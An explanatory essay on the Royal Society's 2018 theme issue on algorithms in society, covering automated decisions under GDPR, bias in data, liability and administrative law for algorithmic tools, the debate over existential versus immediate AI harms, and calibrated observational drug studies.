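# The Royal Society's 2018 theme issue on algorithms in society, edited by Sofia Olhede and Patrick Wolfe

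## What is the 2018 theme issue, and what do its editors claim?

"The growing ubiquity of algorithms in society: implications, impacts and innovations" is a theme issue (a journal issue on one subject) of *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, which covers mathematics, physical science and engineering. Its papers came out in August 2018 as volume 376, issue 2128. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, calls it a "discussion meeting issue" because it grew out of a two-day meeting there on 30 and 31 October 2017. The statisticians Sofia Olhede and Patrick Wolfe hosted the meeting, edited the issue and wrote the introductory article, *The growing ubiquity of algorithms in society* (2018). The issue also contains twelve contributed papers on law, public administration, privacy, medicine, humanitarian mapping and social media.

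Olhede was then a professor at University College London (UCL). Her EPFL staff page, *Sofia Charlotta Olhede*, says she moved to EPFL, a Swiss technical university in Lausanne, in 2019. According to Applied Machine Learning Days, she had also sat on a data governance working group of the Royal Society and the British Academy. The introductory article takes its guiding principle, "human flourishing", from the two academies' 2017 report on data governance. Wolfe, who works on the mathematical foundations of data science, was at Purdue University in Indiana by 2018. Purdue's *Provost Patrick Wolfe* lists an earlier post as founding executive director of UCL's Big Data Institute.

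Bobby Stuijfzand, a data scientist who attended the meeting, describes it in the Jean Golding Institute's *The Growing Ubiquity of Algorithms in Society*. The first day covered law and transparency. Speakers worried about "black box" systems, which reach decisions in ways nobody can reconstruct, and about who would be liable if a self-driving car killed someone and nobody could explain why it drove as it did. One speaker asked, "if something is not testable, can it be contestable?" The second day began with the benefits of algorithms, including work by UN Global Pulse, a United Nations data initiative, on satellite images and radio broadcasts from disaster areas. It then turned to health data and the fact that analysts can often re-identify people in supposedly anonymous records.

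Personal data was front-page news by the time the papers appeared. The European Union had begun to apply its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018. Olhede and Wolfe cite three scandals. The UK's National Health Service had shared the data of 1.6 million patients with DeepMind, Google's AI company. Facebook had allegedly let the data of more than 80 million users reach Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. A breach at the credit agency Equifax had affected nearly 150 million customers.

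The contributors came from different fields. Oswald (2018) wrote *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector* from a university law department, Drew (2018) wrote *Design for data ethics* from a London design consultancy, and Azencott (2018) wrote *Machine learning and genomics* from a French computational biology centre. Hildebrandt (2018) discussed legal theory in *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law*. Shah (2018) argued in *Algorithmic accountability* that the whole enterprise needs "a licence to operate from the public".

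| Author | Question |
|---|---|
| Blacklaws | How transparent should algorithms be, and who answers for them? |
| Hildebrandt | When software learns rules from legal data, is the result law or only regulation? |
| Drew | How can designers turn ethical principles into practice on real data projects? |
| Oswald | What does administrative law require of officials who take an algorithm's advice? |
| Schuemie and colleagues | Can researchers make observational studies in medicine more reproducible? |
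| Quinn and colleagues | Can machine learning map refugee settlements from satellite images? |
| Reed | Should lawmakers regulate AI in advance, or rely on liability first? |
| Shah | How can the public hold the users of algorithms to account? |
| Nissim and Wood | Do technical definitions of privacy match what people mean by the word? |
| Azencott | Can medicine share genomic data widely and still protect patients? |
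| Mikhaylov, Esteve and Campion | How can governments work with other sectors on AI for public services? |
| Bastos and Mercea | What did bots and trolls do in the Brexit campaign, and what do platforms owe the public? |

### Automated decisions and Article 22

The editors define an algorithm as a set of instructions to follow exactly, and give a recipe as an example. Most of the algorithms in the issue are statistical or machine-learning procedures that turn data into decisions. An automated decision is one that such a procedure makes about a person without needing a human to take part, such as an online lender's instant refusal. If a human makes the decision using the procedure's output as advice, as when a police officer reads a risk score, the decision is algorithm-assisted.

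The difference matters legally because Article 22 of GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. However, a firm may automate such a decision if it is needed to enter a contract or if the person has consented, and a member state may authorise others by law. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to step in and can challenge the outcome.

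When the issue came out, there was disagreement over whether the person could also demand an explanation. Olhede and Wolfe write that an explanation must be available on request, and they quote GDPR's recital 71. A recital is part of a regulation's preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. The word "explanation" appears in that recital but not in Article 22. The editors mention that some lawyers find talk of a "right to an explanation" imprecise, but this understates the objection. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, whom they cite on the point, deny in the title of their 2017 paper that the regulation contains such a right.

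### From explanation to prediction

Algorithms are old (the word comes from the name of a ninth-century mathematician, al-Khwarizmi), but they became an ethical problem only recently. Olhede and Wolfe attribute this to changes in data and computing. Researchers once collected data sparingly, at some expense, and according to a design fixed beforehand. Data now accumulate incidentally, in large quantities and often without any design. Computing power grew over the same period. Prediction methods can be made arbitrarily complex, but more complex methods need more data, and a shortage of data long kept neural networks (models that pass their inputs through layers of adjustable weights) from working well at scale. The shortage eased from the mid-2000s, and neural networks became competitive in speech recognition, image recognition and translation.

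They brought a different idea of what a model is for. An explanatory model describes how the data arose, simply enough for a person to interpret, such as a straight line that relates one quantity to another, plus some random variation. A predictive model is judged only by how well it predicts new observations, whether or not anyone can interpret it. The editors take this contrast from the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote about the "two cultures" of statistics in 2001. They credit a sharper version to Galit Shmueli, whose work they describe as being "in this discussion issue", and go straight on to David Hand's warnings about data-driven prediction. Neither wrote for the issue; Shmueli's paper appeared in 2010 and Hand's in 2009, both in other journals.

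Olhede and Wolfe see value in prediction, but they worry about losing explanations. They suspect that scientists found so many simple laws partly because they were looking for them, and they doubt that anyone with little data could have discovered relationships as complex as those behind the weather. Simplicity has little value in an explanation that predicts nothing. But a model can predict well from an association without showing what would happen if somebody intervened to change one of the inputs, and controlling a system usually requires knowing that. Statisticians also can't promise much about people who resemble nobody else in the data. For these outliers, the editors raise the possibility of setting the prediction aside and offering whatever options are open to the nearest large group.

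The editors' main example is a hiring algorithm that uses a CV's font as one of its inputs. The font might well improve the predictions, but most people would still feel uneasy about hiring on that basis. The editors then ask what follows if font correlates with gender or ethnicity.

They take the example no further, but invented numbers show how it would work. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and past managers, who ignored fonts, hired 30 of the men and 10 of the women. Suppose 20 of the men and 60 of the women use font A, and that within each sex font made no difference to who was hired. Then 6 men and 6 women with font A got jobs, which is 12 out of 80, or 15 per cent. Among the other 120 applicants, 28 got jobs, or 23 per cent. A model trained on these records to predict who gets hired will give applicants who use font A lower scores. The model has no information about anyone's gender,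 but using the font makes it more accurate and passes the old managers' preference for men on to the next round of applicants. Someone who had to write an explanatory model would have had to state why font should matter to the job, and the problem would have come to light then.

### Bias that more data does not cure

Twenty thousand applicants with the same habits would produce the same two percentages. The editors argue that more data does not in general remove bias, though people tend to assume that enough of it will. They give two reasons. First, the sample may be skewed. When residents used mobile phones to report problems with city streets, the reports reflected the density of phones rather than of potholes, so a repair crew guided by them would favour the districts with the most phones. Second, data can record a bias already present in society. Arrest rates may differ by race, and an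 arrest record depends on where and whom the police chose to stop as well as on who broke the law.

These problems need different remedies, which the editors do not quite spell out. A better sample would fix the street reports but not the arrest records, since even a file of every arrest would have the same bias.

Olhede and Wolfe warn that an organisation that deletes gender or race from its data in order to be fair can make bias impossible to correct, because other variables still reflect the deleted information. In the font example, 10 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men got jobs whatever font they used, so font added nothing once gender was known. If the gender column is deleted, font and its effect remain, but an analyst can no longer check whether font matters once gender is known. The warning against treating deletion as a cure-all holds up well, but the editors go too far when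 they write that without the sensitive information no correction is possible. Michael Veale and Reuben Binns, in a 2017 paper that the editors cite, discuss ways to reduce discrimination without collecting sensitive data.

The introduction also briefly discusses what would count as a fair result. It mentions fairness between individuals, under which similar people get similar treatment, and fairness between groups, under which membership of a group should not determine the treatment. The editors remark that group fairness "often fails", citing Alexandra Chouldechova's work on scores that predict reoffending. The result behind this remark is that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot in general both mean the same thing for members of each group and produce false alarms and misses equally often in each, so somebody has to choose which kind of equality to give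 up.

### Explanations, stakes and standards

The editors think organisations should explain a decision more fully when more is at stake. Very good average performance may be enough for a minor decision, but someone who has lost a mortgage or parole is owed a fuller explanation. The editors observe that people already trust engines and medicines they do not understand, but expect them to meet standards of safety and reasonable performance.

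That comparison is weaker than it looks. A faulty engine breaks down where its owner can see it. When a bank wrongly refuses a mortgage, nobody finds out that the applicant would have repaid, so the performance figures that are supposed to stand in for an explanation are missing just where a rejected applicant would want them. The editors are on firmer ground about explanations that explain nothing. To tell someone that "a ten layer neural network was trained" and scored on its mean-squared error has the look of transparency and almost no content. They are also careful about the word "performance". A designer can aim for a good average, or can accept a worse average so as to limit the harm to those whom the system serves worst, and in general no design is best on every measure at once. (They connect that choice, briefly, to a designer's liability for negligence.)

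The editors attribute these difficulties to technology outpacing ethical and regulatory frameworks. They compare the public debate to a seesaw between enthusiasm for progress and alarm about privacy and ethics. They offer no measurement of this, and it is best read as their impression after some years in such discussions. They propose informed debate across disciplines that sets out the trade-offs plainly, with technical and professional standards as a "soft approach" where regulation lags. They cite a 2016 British standard on the ethical design of robots and projects at the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. They also want standards for cleaning data, a step that almost every algorithm needs and that can disadvantage people outside the mainstream without anyone noticing. Finally, they raise the idea of linking the ethics boards that technology companies were then setting up to an independent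 body.

A standard can fill a gap in the law only if somebody adopts it and somebody else checks that it is followed, and the introduction contains little about adoption or checking. Olhede returned to these practical issues in 2020, when the UK dropped the algorithm-predicted school grades it had used after the pandemic stopped exams. EPFL's *Special Issue on Algorithms and Ethics now available* quotes her on the "careful work" needed to turn principles and their trade-offs into code.

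### Do existential fears crowd out nearer ones?

In the introduction, Olhede and Wolfe write that existential fears, such as autonomous weapons "going haywire", often dominate the public debate, while more immediate concerns about privacy and bias do not. This claim has outlasted the others in the introduction. They cite sources for the privacy scandals but none for the claim that existential fears dominate. They suggest the opposite in their closing discussion, where they name bias, privacy and the economic dangers of automation as the topics that had caught popular interest.

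The article also predates general-purpose language models. Its authors had in mind systems built for a single task, such as sorting CVs, scoring offenders or recognising images, and in 2018 few people would have seen such systems as a threat to humanity's survival. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) say the dispute became prominent with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. They trace its roots to older worries, and cite a 2016 comment in *Nature* by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo that Olhede and Wolfe had also cited. Before ChatGPT, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) had already said that stories of superintelligence, however important, may distract from the pressing issues of the day.

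The claim became stronger after ChatGPT was released. An editorial in *Nature* in 2023 told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. In Scientific American, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, called wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography the real threat, and the potential for extinction "imagined". Hanna and Bender went further than Olhede and Wolfe, who had complained about proportion, by saying that the danger of extinction was not real. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a paper on how to assess risks in public, replied to the *Nature* editorial and noted that the question had by then reached the White House and Downing Street.

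In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms today. In their version, such talk raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussion while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to frame the debate around the future, and turns legislators towards technology that does not exist yet. They find no evidence that it caused investment to rise. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. Extra money could in any case pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. They answer the point about executives by noting that academics, politicians and civil society figures also signed the best-known public statement on extinction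 risk. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, though readers can check the paper's reasoning for themselves.

Hoes and Gilardi directly tested whether existential fears about AI crowd out nearer ones. In 2024 they ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how great their impact would be. If existential fears do crowd out nearer ones, people who have just read about catastrophe should rate bias or misinformation as less of a worry.

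On the whole, the existential headlines did not distract readers from immediate harms. They raised the perceived capability of AI to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and in the first experiment they also raised the rating for immediate harms, by 0.18. In the second, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction hypothesis predicts, but the result just missed significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was the largest. People in its treatment and control groups alike thought immediate harms likelier than existential ones, so existential fears did not dominate among those surveyed, at least by 2024. In a University of Zurich news item, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not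 "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

That is good evidence about individual readers in the minutes after they see a headline. It bears less on Olhede and Wolfe's claim, which was about public debate. A participant can rate every danger on the list highly, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited sitting days, so they have to choose which dangers to cover.

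*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from September, calls the distraction claim contested. It sets Hoes and Gilardi's result against an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas leave out documented harms. It also says that survey experiments cannot settle some questions, including those about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should draw no sharp disciplinary line between catastrophic risks and other risks, which means it would cover both a biased hiring system and a runaway weapon.

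## How do the legal and policy papers propose to hold algorithmic decisions to account?

Speakers at the 2017 meeting had asked who would be liable for a self-driving car's unexplained crash. Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, gives the issue's most direct answer in *How should we regulate artificial intelligence?* (2018). He argues that existing liability law can deal with most such cases, as long as the makers of AI can explain its decisions, and that it is too early for a general law on AI.

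### Liability first

Reed argues that legislators should wait to regulate AI because nobody can foresee all the risks of handing human decisions to it, which many people see as a reason to regulate early. Legislators cannot write rules to fit risks they do not know, and a general law would have to fit a medical scanner, a lender's software and a car alike. The law already makes particular people and companies responsible for harm. If a hospital's software misses a tumour, the patient can sue the hospital, which can then pursue the supplier. Reed would add new rules only where AI clearly creates a risk that the existing ones cannot handle. The UK Parliament had just added one such rule when the paper appeared. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act of July 2018, an insurer must compensate the victims of a crash that an insured car caused while driving itself, and can then recover the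 money from whoever was at fault.

Someone who sues usually has to show what went wrong, so this approach depends on explanations. Ex post transparency means being able to reconstruct afterwards why a system decided as it did. An investigator has a single decision to explain, and can run the software on the same scan again, alter parts of the image and see when the result changes. Reed considers this sufficient if the main aim is to compensate victims. Ex ante transparency means being able to explain, before anyone uses a system, how it will decide. This is harder because the explanation has to hold for cases that have not come up yet. Requiring it everywhere would rule out neural networks for some purposes. Reed would require it only where AI puts fundamental rights at risk or where the public needs reassurance that a technology is safe, and otherwise recommends "masterly inactivity".

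The exception for fundamental rights is broad, because decisions about policing, parole, asylum, welfare and hiring all affect such rights. Several of the other contributors are concerned with decisions like these. Compensation also helps only people who know that something went wrong, and a wrongly rejected borrower, unlike a crash victim, usually does not know.

Olhede and Wolfe object that even a careful investigation may not find the deciding factor, because many variables in a large dataset rise and fall together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In an invented example, a lender's past customers all had savings equal to their annual income. One model gives applicants 2 points for every £1,000 of income. Another gives 1 point for every £1,000 of income and 1 for every £1,000 of savings. Both would have scored every past customer identically, so the lender cannot tell from its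 records which is better. An applicant with £20,000 of each gets 40 points from either model and is refused, because the lender requires 50. With the same savings, the applicant would have needed an income of £25,000 to be accepted under the first model and £30,000 under the second.

An investigator who has the model the lender used can still tell which answer is true of it. But with thousands of inputs there may be no short answer, and changing one input alone can produce an applicant unlike anyone in the records. The editors suggest technical standards for such investigations. How much the problem matters depends on what the claimant has to prove. An applicant who alleges that a lender refused a loan because of race needs to identify the deciding factor, while a passenger hurt in a crash does not if the law makes the insurer pay regardless.

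Even a full explanation may not settle who is to blame. Olhede and Wolfe compare an algorithm to a recipe and data to the ingredients, since either can make a dish taste bad. They cite Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from people's searches, as a case where analysts misunderstood how the thing they were measuring changes over time. One company may supply the data, another may design the algorithm and a third may rely on the result. If the supply of data fails, performance drops, and somebody has to say at what point a decision becomes void. Courts have long divided blame between firms, but here they would lack evidence. A record of the data and the version of the model behind each decision would supply much of it.

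### Old rules for officials with new tools

Public bodies must also follow administrative law, which in England governs how officials use the discretion that Parliament gives them. A court can quash a decision that breaks it. Oswald argues that this law is flexible enough to handle many of the problems of algorithm-assisted decisions. The main British example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) of Durham Constabulary in north-east England, which has since stopped using it. HART forecast the risk that a suspect would reoffend. Custody officers consulted it when choosing whom to send to Checkpoint, a programme that kept some offenders out of court and helped them with problems such as addiction.

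HART was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each learn from a different random sample of past cases and then vote. Durham was open about the method and the input data. But the trees contained more than 4.2 million decision points, so a suspect could have read everything the force disclosed and still not known why a particular score was high.

Oswald finds a better guide to what people need to know in the law on giving reasons. English courts have avoided imposing a general duty to give reasons, but when they examine an official's reasons, those reasons must leave no substantial doubt about whether the official made a legal error. People also have a right to know the "gist" of the case against them while they can still answer it, which for a risk score could mean the factors that most affected it. The right amount of detail varies. An officer who has to decide quickly whether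 to make an arrest in a violent home may not benefit from a list of the forecast's uncertainties, but the force's managers should have one. A parole board has more time, and its decision can do great harm to a prisoner or a victim, so it needs a much fuller explanation.

Officials must also take account of relevant considerations and ignore irrelevant ones, but lawyers and statisticians mean different things by "relevant". The criminologist Richard Berk has written that if shoe size helps to predict reoffending, it can go into the model, and that the reason it helps is "immaterial". To a lawyer, a decision based on shoe size may be unlawful however accurate it is. Oswald expects courts to tolerate a predictor that has an explainable and justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, even without direct proof that it causes the outcome. Some predictors would still be hard to judge. In 1926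 the Court of Appeal let a local authority dismiss all its married women teachers, and Oswald wonders how people would react today if an algorithm used marriage as an input.

High accuracy in tests does not guarantee that a program relies on relevant information. Oswald cites an experiment by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues with programs that classified texts as Christian or atheist. One did well on the test data but relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Re". People who went by the accuracy figures tended to pick the worse program, while those who saw explanations of individual predictions could spot the flaw.

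The rule that most constrains the use of a tool like HART forbids officials to surrender their discretion. An official who blindly follows a policy or rubber-stamps someone else's advice acts unlawfully, and Oswald thinks the same could hold for unthinking reliance on a risk score. HART used only Durham's own records, not those of neighbouring forces or the Police National Computer, so an officer might know things it left out, such as a suspect's new job, state of health or links to organised crime. To keep someone in custody after charge, an officer may also need reasonable grounds for believing that detention is necessary to prevent an offence. A forecast of reoffending is relevant to that decision, but it does not show whether detention is necessary.

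The psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl argued the opposite in 1996. If an equation predicts that a student will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the reverse, they said, the school cannot act on both, so it should use whichever method is more accurate. If the committee knows something that the equation leaves out, the school should add it to the equation. Oswald accepts that an algorithm may predict better from the same facts, but replies that facts about family or health can lose much of their meaning when someone turns them into data. He also says that a university may want to admit students from deprived backgrounds even if they run a higher risk of failing. The second reply is stronger, because better data would not weaken it. The first leaves open whether officials who override a score do any better than the score, which an organisation can find out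 only by recording the overrides and their outcomes.

Later legal scholars have been less confident in the old rules. Williams (2021), in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, says that administrative law can help to control algorithms but must become more sophisticated, for example about errors that a system repeats on a large scale. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, examines the rule against delegation, part of the law on surrendered discretion. The rule took shape in the 1940s and now permits a great deal of delegation within government. Butler concludes that it faces serious challenges in dealing with algorithms. It may not stop ministers from leaving some decisions to software, since it already lets them leave most to civil servants.

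### When the rule is in the software

If officials simply carry out what software produces, the people who built it have in effect made the decision. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt made this point in *From Text-Driven Law to Automated Regulation* (2019), lecture slides from COHUBICOL, her research project on computational law. She argued that front-line officials need the power to decide, and that algorithmic decision-making moves that power to the developer. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* (2026) describes the same shift, in which choices about data and objectives shape a decision before anyone looks at an individual case.

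In *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law*, Hildebrandt distinguishes between code-driven and data-driven regulation. In code-driven regulation, people write "if this, then that" rules into software in advance, as in a benefits system that rejects every claimant with savings above a fixed limit. In data-driven regulation, the software derives its own rules from data, such as thousands of past judgments. *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (2026) still uses this distinction to describe the AI that lawyers and courts work with.

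If claimants can see a code-driven rule, even a crude one, they can argue that the statute means something else, but a data-driven system gives them no such text to argue about. Hildebrandt discusses programs that predict how a court will rule or pick out legal arguments from documents, and asks whether using them counts as law or as regulation. A speed bump only regulates drivers, whereas law also lets people dispute what a rule means and whether it applies to them. Explaining how a program works does not restore their ability to do this. Hildebrandt (2019) remarks in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* that a court cannot justify a ruling by reporting the judge's political preferences or breakfast (Oswald quotes the passage from an earlier version).

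Her remedy is "agonistic machine learning", from the Greek word for a contest. Developers, lawyers and the people subject to the decisions would have to question a system and its design adversarially, as opposing sides do in court. A claimant's lawyer might challenge the developers' choice of past cases or of the outcome to predict, and might present a rival model that reached a different result. This goes further than Reed's proposal, which only requires an investigator to find out why an existing system produced a particular decision. It would also cost much more. Few people who have lost a benefit could pay an expert to build a rival model, so the idea probably needs public money or organisations that bring cases for many claimants at once.

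### Transparency or checks on results?

Christina Blacklaws, who became president of the Law Society of England and Wales in 2018, discusses transparency and accountability together and looks to GDPR for protection. Olhede and Wolfe similarly write that accountability is hard to enforce without transparency, but that complex algorithms are hard to explain. Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, warns against treating apparent transparency as a cure-all. In *Algorithmic accountability*, Shah would rather check whether a system affects some groups worse than others and make sure that people can challenge its decisions.

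Such a check works even when nobody can explain the system, because it needs only the decisions and the groups that people belong to. It can also reveal harm that no single victim could notice. But it requires records of race or sex, which organisations anxious to look fair often delete, and somebody still has to judge whether an unequal result is justified.

English judges have since demanded something close to this. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges held that this did not excuse the force from its duty under equality law, which Oswald had listed among the rules that apply to such tools.

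Shah also wants public bodies to bargain harder with companies that need their data. The facial recognition case shows why, since a police force or hospital with data a supplier wants can ask for access to the system in return and then test it. Shah calls on all regulators, not only data regulators, to respond to new technology, and worries that a few companies may monopolise data. On public trust, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of Shah's view says that stem cell technology was developed alongside careful public discussion and adopted quickly, while a public backlash stalled genetic modification. Shah concludes that organisations should make their algorithms more trustworthy instead of asking the public for more trust.

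The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which advised the UK government, put more weight on disclosure. Its *Public trust and transparency* (2020) called for public bodies to be required to be open about algorithms that significantly influence important decisions about individuals. CDEI agreed with Shah, however, that greater transparency would not inevitably bring greater trust. In 2024 the government required its own departments to publish records of such tools, through policy rather than statute.

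Two of the papers cover work done before any dispute arises. Drew draws on practical experience of data projects, treats ethics as part of design, and wants governments to show that a project has public value. Mikhaylov, Esteve and Campion argue that governments cannot bring AI into public services alone, and discuss how to manage partnerships with universities and companies. These partnerships also mean that more parties might be to blame for a bad decision, so a contract needs to settle who is responsible for the data and who for the algorithm.

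### The law since 2018

In 2024 the European Union adopted a general law, the AI Act, instead of waiting as Reed advised, though the Act's core closely resembles Reed's exception. It leaves most software alone and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff, lenders to assess people's credit, and authorities to handle benefits or asylum claims. Before selling such a system, a company must document how it works and give customers enough information to interpret its output, which provides ex ante transparency where fundamental rights are at stake. Article 86 adds ex post transparency by letting people whom such a decision seriously affects demand a clear explanation of the system's role in it, even if a human made the final decision. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias,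 which makes the kind of check Shah proposes easier to run.

The Act's timetable lends some support to Reed's warning about haste. Under the original text, the high-risk duties were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were not ready.

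In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, under which courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. Of all the EU's proposals it came closest to what Reed's approach needs, because victims can rarely explain a system themselves. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) notes that the draft appeared not to apply where a human overseer stood between the AI's output and the damage. It might therefore not have covered many algorithm-assisted decisions, including those of Durham's custody officers.

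A revised Product Liability Directive did become law. It covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Victims of a defective product do not have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. This partly meets Olhede and Wolfe's objection, since a maker can no longer count on winning just because nobody can isolate the deciding factor. But the directive compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not cover a wrongly refused loan or job. Even for the harms it covers, *AI product liability under EU and Canadian laws* (2026) calls the legal literature "scattered and underdeveloped", so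 courts that proceed step by step, as Reed recommends, have little scholarship to draw on.

Meanwhile the EU's Court of Justice has strengthened GDPR. In 2023 it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender relies on it heavily, so the article can still apply when a lender signs off on the decision. In 2025 it ruled that a company must explain which personal data it used and how, in terms the person can understand, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. The 2025 ruling relied on a different article of GDPR from the one at the centre of the 2018 dispute, but it gives people much of the "right to an explanation" that some lawyers had said did not exist.

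The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's rules by replacing the British version of Article 22. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions without needing the person's consent, a contract or a specific law. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them respond, and give them a way to contest it and get a human to step in. These remedies mostly operate after the decision, as Reed would prefer. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no human had a "meaningful" part in it, a test that reflects Oswald's worry about rubber-stamping. An official who thinks briefly and then defers to the score may still count as having had a meaningful part.

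Olhede and Wolfe also found it "easy to imagine" that societies might propose laws requiring algorithms to identify themselves as non-human at the start of an interaction. California enacted a version within two months. Since July 2019, its law has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is broader. It requires companies to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (2026) points out that the Act contains no general duty to disclose who owns a chatbot or how it makes money. Enforcing disclosure rules also depends on finding the operator, which is difficult when people running fake accounts to sway a vote have a strong incentive to hide.

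## What do the papers on health data, privacy, satellite images and social media find?

People must be able to detect an algorithm's mistakes before they can hold its users to account for them. This is difficult when medical researchers estimate the effects of drugs from insurance and hospital records, because they don't know the true effects. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration*, measure the error by applying the same procedure to questions with known answers.

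### Testing a method on ingrown nails

In a clinical trial, researchers assign drugs at random, but in an observational study doctors and patients have already chosen them, so people on different drugs may also differ in age or in how ill they were at the start. Research teams correct for this in different ways and often publish conflicting results, sometimes from the same data. Schuemie and colleagues instead used one procedure to answer thousands of questions and published all the answers.

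They compared 17 treatments for depression, including psychotherapy and electroconvulsive therapy, on 22 outcomes ranging from nausea to stroke. That makes 17 × 16 × 22 = 5,984 questions, but only half are distinct because each pair of treatments is counted in both directions. They obtained 17,718 hazard ratios from four American insurance databases, leaving out comparisons with fewer than 2,500 patients on either treatment. A hazard ratio compares how quickly an outcome occurs in two groups. A ratio of 2 for stroke means that, among patients who have not yet had a stroke, those in the first group are having strokes at twice the rate of those in the second. A ratio of 1 means there is no difference.

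To make the groups comparable, the software gave each patient a propensity score, the probability that someone with that patient's characteristics would get one treatment rather than the other. It then sorted patients into ten bands by score and compared the treatments within each band. An earlier study of antidepressants and stroke had used 74 hand-picked characteristics. To compare duloxetine with sertraline, Schuemie and colleagues let the software choose from 59,038 characteristics, all of which were well balanced between the two groups afterwards. But the method cannot balance characteristics that the insurer never recorded.

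The negative controls measure the bias that remains. They are 52 outcomes, such as ingrown nails, that no depression treatment is believed to cause, so the true hazard ratio is 1. If one drug appears to cause ingrown nails, perhaps because doctors give it to older people, the estimate's distance from 1 shows the method's bias. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (2022) mentions a flu vaccination study that used hospital admissions for injury in the same way. Schuemie and colleagues also needed controls with a real effect of known size, which are scarce, so they made them by adding simulated cases to the negative controls until the true ratio was 1.5, 2 or 4.

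The last step, empirical calibration, adjusts each result for the bias that the controls revealed. The calculation uses logarithms of hazard ratios. Suppose a study finds a ratio of 1.20, whose logarithm is 0.182 with a standard error of 0.08. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 1.40, which excludes 1, so the harm is statistically significant. Suppose also that the negative controls came out too high by 0.05 on average, and that their biases had a standard deviation of 0.10. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2023) sets out the simplest version of the adjustment for p-values. The researcher subtracts the 0.05 from the logarithm and combines the two sources of uncertainty into a standard error of √(0.08² + 0.10²) = 0.128. The interval becomes 0.89 to 1.47, which includes 1, so the harm is no longer significant.

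Calibration made the four databases agree more. Among the 2,570 comparisons possible in all four, the share with little disagreement rose from 58 to 83 per cent. The results were also consistent with one another. When drug A looked riskier than B, and B riskier than C, A looked riskier than C in 96 per cent of cases. This second check is weaker because bias can also produce consistent results. If doctors give A to the sickest patients and C to the healthiest, A will look riskiest and C safest even if all three drugs are equally safe.

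Comparison with clinical trials was a harder test, and the results agreed with four of five trial findings. The exception was bupropion. Trials show that it causes fewer sexual problems than several rival drugs, but three of the databases linked it to more. Schuemie and colleagues suspect that patients who took bupropion already differed in ways that were not recorded. This is plausible because guidelines suggest the drug for people who have had sexual side effects on other antidepressants. It would mean that a serious bias remained despite the propensity scores and the controls.

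They also collected 59,196 estimates from the abstracts of published observational studies. More than 80 per cent were statistically significant, with a sharp cut-off at p = 0.05, the conventional threshold. Their own results had no such cut-off. Some difference is expected, because researchers tend to test effects they have reason to suspect and to put their most striking numbers in the abstract. But neither habit easily explains the sharp cut-off. The most likely cause is that results just short of significance often go unreported.

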